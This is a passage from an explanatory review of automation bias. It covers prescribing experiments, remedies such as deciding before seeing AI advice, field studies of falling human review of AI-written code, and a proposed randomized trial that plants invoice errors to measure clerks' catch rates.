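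The result from Lyell and colleagues is weak evidence that complexity doesn't matter, because their complex scenarios were barely harder than their simple ones. Without alerts, students missed 46% of the dangerous medicines in simple scenarios and 48% in complex ones. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in complexity may have been too small.

Complexity did change how students checked. According to *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), an analysis of the same experiment, students opened the relevant drug reference about equally often in simple and complex scenarios. But when they opened any reference, the share of time they spent reading references fell from 33.6% in simple scenarios to 19.5% in complex ones. Complex scenarios took about twice as long, so total reading time was similar, at roughly a minute, but it had to cover eight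 medicines instead of three.

A rule that people must open every reference would therefore take more effort in a complex case and could lead to shallower reading. Even in this experiment, when the software was wrong, 46% of students missed the error despite opening the reference that revealed it, compared with 35% when there were no alerts.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed earlier studies and concluded that automation bias seems to depend on how much mental effort a decision demands. They suggested reducing this mental load. However, a separate analysis of the prescribing experiment found that students who missed dangerous medicines experienced less load than those who caught them. The students who missed them may have put less effort into checking. An employer that measured only mental load could therefore mistake careless work for an easier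 task.

### When a person and a machine do better together

Research on remedies was thin when the first broad reviews appeared. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, listed several ways to reduce the bias: training, accountability, the position of advice on the screen, updated confidence levels, and giving information instead of recommendations. In 2017, Lyell and colleagues wrote that remedies had achieved little success, and they cited only five studies. That verdict was slightly harsh, because one of the five was the accountability experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which participants made fewer errors.

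Lyell and Coiera also found that few studies had tested whether people made significantly more errors with automation than a control group did without it. Researchers need that comparison to know how many errors a remedy could prevent by making people rely less on the automation.

Newer reviews can draw on better trials, but most of these test AI assistance rather than remedies. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. In a trial of diagnostic reasoning, doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez selected the studies without a second reviewer. The review also excludes preprints, so it leaves out much of the recent work on chatbots.

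A person improves on a machine only if she corrects more of its wrong answers than she spoils of its right ones. Suppose the machine is right in a share *a* of cases. She corrects a share *g* of its errors and replaces a share *s* of its right answers with wrong ones. Together they are more accurate than the machine alone if:

(1 − a)·g > a·s

*g* has to be more than 2.3 times as large as *s* if the machine is right 70% of the time, and more than 11.5 times as large if it is right 92% of the time. A remedy that makes people somewhat more sceptical of everything can therefore improve decisions with a less accurate machine and worsen them with a more accurate one.

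People also differ in how selectively they follow recommendations. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two halves by how often they followed bad recommendations. The half that followed them less often scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI. In the other half, no group clearly beat both. Sorting people by their mistakes and then comparing their accuracy is partly circular, but the pattern was similar when the researchers sorted people by their first ten minutes and compared them on the next ten.

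On hard questions under time pressure, the half of participants who relied more on bad advice scored about 70% when they decided before seeing the advice and 55% when they saw it immediately. For the other half, deciding first mainly took longer. An employer could plant errors to find out who needs a slower procedure, but this difference between the two halves is an exploratory finding from a single 20-minute session.

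### From the laboratory to the workplace

Testing a remedy on students can overstate or understate how well it would work for professionals. Students may follow more bad advice, which leaves more errors to prevent, but they may also lack the knowledge to spot an error when they check. In the prescribing experiment, students caught only 51% of the dangerous medicines without any alerts, so a remedy that completely removed the faulty software's influence would have raised the catch rate from 22% to just that level. Experienced pharmacists would presumably catch more on their own, so a remedy could help them more.

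An experiment that lasts an hour or two usually tests a remedy while it is new, so it overstates the benefit of prompts that people later click through and may understate the benefit of practice that builds a habit. Long use of AI can also change the people who check it. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period might explain the drop. If it reflects lost skill, asking these doctors to decide before they see the AI's answer would help less each year.

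The rate of errors in the advice can distort an experiment's result even more. Advice was wrong or second-best 40% of the time in the alien experiment and wrong 30% of the time for the radiologists. At such rates, people using a remedy have many errors to catch and fewer correct outputs to spoil. The same remedy can do net harm where errors are rare, as the clerk's break-even calculation showed.

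Frequent errors in an experiment may put everyone on guard, including the control group. The experiment would then understate how much the remedy helps in a workplace where errors are rarer. But people miss more errors when errors are rare, and the remedy may not reverse that.

Researchers also often test several changes at once, as they did with the traffic light for doctors and Skitka's most effective briefing. Such a test can fairly estimate the effect of the whole package, but an employer that copies only the cheapest part may get no benefit. Adding parts can also make the results worse, as a second kind of question seemed to do in the writing experiment by Ghosh and colleagues.

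### Reviewing code at volume

Software companies provide some of the best recent evidence on workplace checking, because their systems record who reviewed each change. A developer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague can comment on it, approve it or ask for corrections before someone merges it into the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

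The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table converts these shares into approximate numbers.

| | For every 100 pull requests before | For the 310 that replaced them |
|---|---|---|
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | about 150 |
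| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |

Reviewers as a group wrote comments on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but they couldn't keep up with the growing total, so the share with written comments nearly halved. A manager who saw only the falling percentages might blame carelessness and order a course on automation bias, when the reviewers mainly lacked time.

Reviewers seemed to check AI-written code at least as carefully as other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. After the goal was announced, they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The company decided which changes got the label, so the comparison may be biased.

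Remedies that add time to each review are hard to introduce in such a workplace. In the alien experiment, deciding first with the timer made each decision take about a third longer. If reviewers already handle twice as many changes as before, their employer has to hire more reviewers, reduce the number of changes or choose which changes should get the slower procedure.

Other field studies suggest that missing reviews are concentrated among certain people and projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. Among people who ran fleets of coding agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was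 already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents can't fully explain why it is so low.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merged almost nothing without review. Among projects that merged some changes without review, the share of agent-written changes that went unreviewed was 69% for tests, 41% for code reorganisation and 25% for bug fixes. This may be sensible if developers are saving their attention for riskier changes, though tests may be riskier than they look because a faulty test can hide later bugs.

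By contrast, *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests co-written by people and AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing also got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members. The studies cover different projects and count differently. A typical project can review nearly everything even if most changes overall go unreviewed, because those changes can come from a few very active projects.

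How quickly people approve work is also a poor guide to how carefully they check it. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than human ones, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. People may give agents easier tasks, which need less review.

### What revert rates can and cannot show

At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts, which undo changes that have already been merged, did not rise as a share of pull requests as human review declined. This is evidence against a sudden increase in obvious, serious failures, but it can't show that people checked as well as before.

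The revert rate can stay the same even when reviewers catch a smaller share of faults, because it also depends on how many changes are faulty and how many of the missed faults lead someone to undo the change. Suppose ten of every 100 changes are faulty, reviewers catch six, and developers later revert two of the four that get through. Now suppose better tools reduce the faulty changes to five, but reviewers catch only one. Four still get through and developers still revert two, although the catch rate has fallen from 60% to 20%.

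Developers may repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, especially when AI makes repairs easy. At one company, bug fixes per developer grew an estimated 2.6-fold and reverts 1.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The data did not show whether the extra fixes addressed old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring. None of these measures would reveal an undiscovered security hole or code that will be hard to maintain in two years.

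Merge rates are an even weaker measure of checking, because a high rate can mean either good code or lenient reviewers. The company's rate drifted from 91% to 85%, which could mean that reviewers rejected more changes or that developers abandoned more. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics had the most influence on whether a change was merged.

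To measure a catch rate, the company would have to know which changes were faulty. It could have experts re-examine a random sample of approved changes, or plant known faults and stop any that reviewers miss from reaching the product.

### A trial of two remedies

A better trial would test remedies on people's ordinary work for months. Suppose several employers use the same invoice program, which gets about one invoice in 100 wrong, and together employ 60 clerks who each handle 500 invoices a month. Researchers could randomly assign 15 clerks to each of four groups for six months. One group would work as usual, another would decide before seeing the program's answer, a third would see red marks on doubtful invoices, and the last would do both.

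This arrangement lets the researchers test each remedy by comparing the 30 clerks who have it with the 30 who don't. They can also check whether the combination has less effect than the remedies' separate effects added together, although detecting an interaction as large as a remedy's main effect would take about four times as many clerks.

The researchers would plant one error in every 100 invoices, so that they have known errors to score clerks against, and automatically cancel payment of the altered invoices. This would double the error rate but keep it far below the 30% to 50% common in experiments. Clerks would get no feedback on planted errors during the trial, since feedback could itself improve their checking. A separate audit of randomly chosen real invoices would show whether clerks treated planted and natural errors alike.

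Each clerk would check about 30 invoices with planted errors, or 1,800 across all clerks. That is enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70%, if results from the same clerk are only weakly correlated (0.05). Checking the 1,800 invoices at 60 seconds each would take about 30 hours and cost $1,080 in wages.

The researchers would also count the correct invoices that clerks held back, which adds little work because someone has to investigate every hold anyway. The program would log the time spent on each invoice, including the remedy. Logs are better than asking people how carefully they check. In Pyae's 2026 survey of 153 frequent chatbot users (*Verification Without Distrust*), 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it, but most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a source.

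Before the trial starts, the researchers should commit to reporting results separately for new and experienced clerks, simple and complex invoices, and quiet and busy days. They should also compare the first three months with the last three. Data from the last three months alone would show each remedy's effect on the catch rate to within about eight percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal whether a large early gain had disappeared, but not to detect a small decline.

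A trial with a more reliable program would have to be much larger. If the researchers planted only one error in 1,000 invoices, to match a program that is rarely wrong, each clerk would see about three planted errors in six months, and the same comparison would need about 260 clerks.
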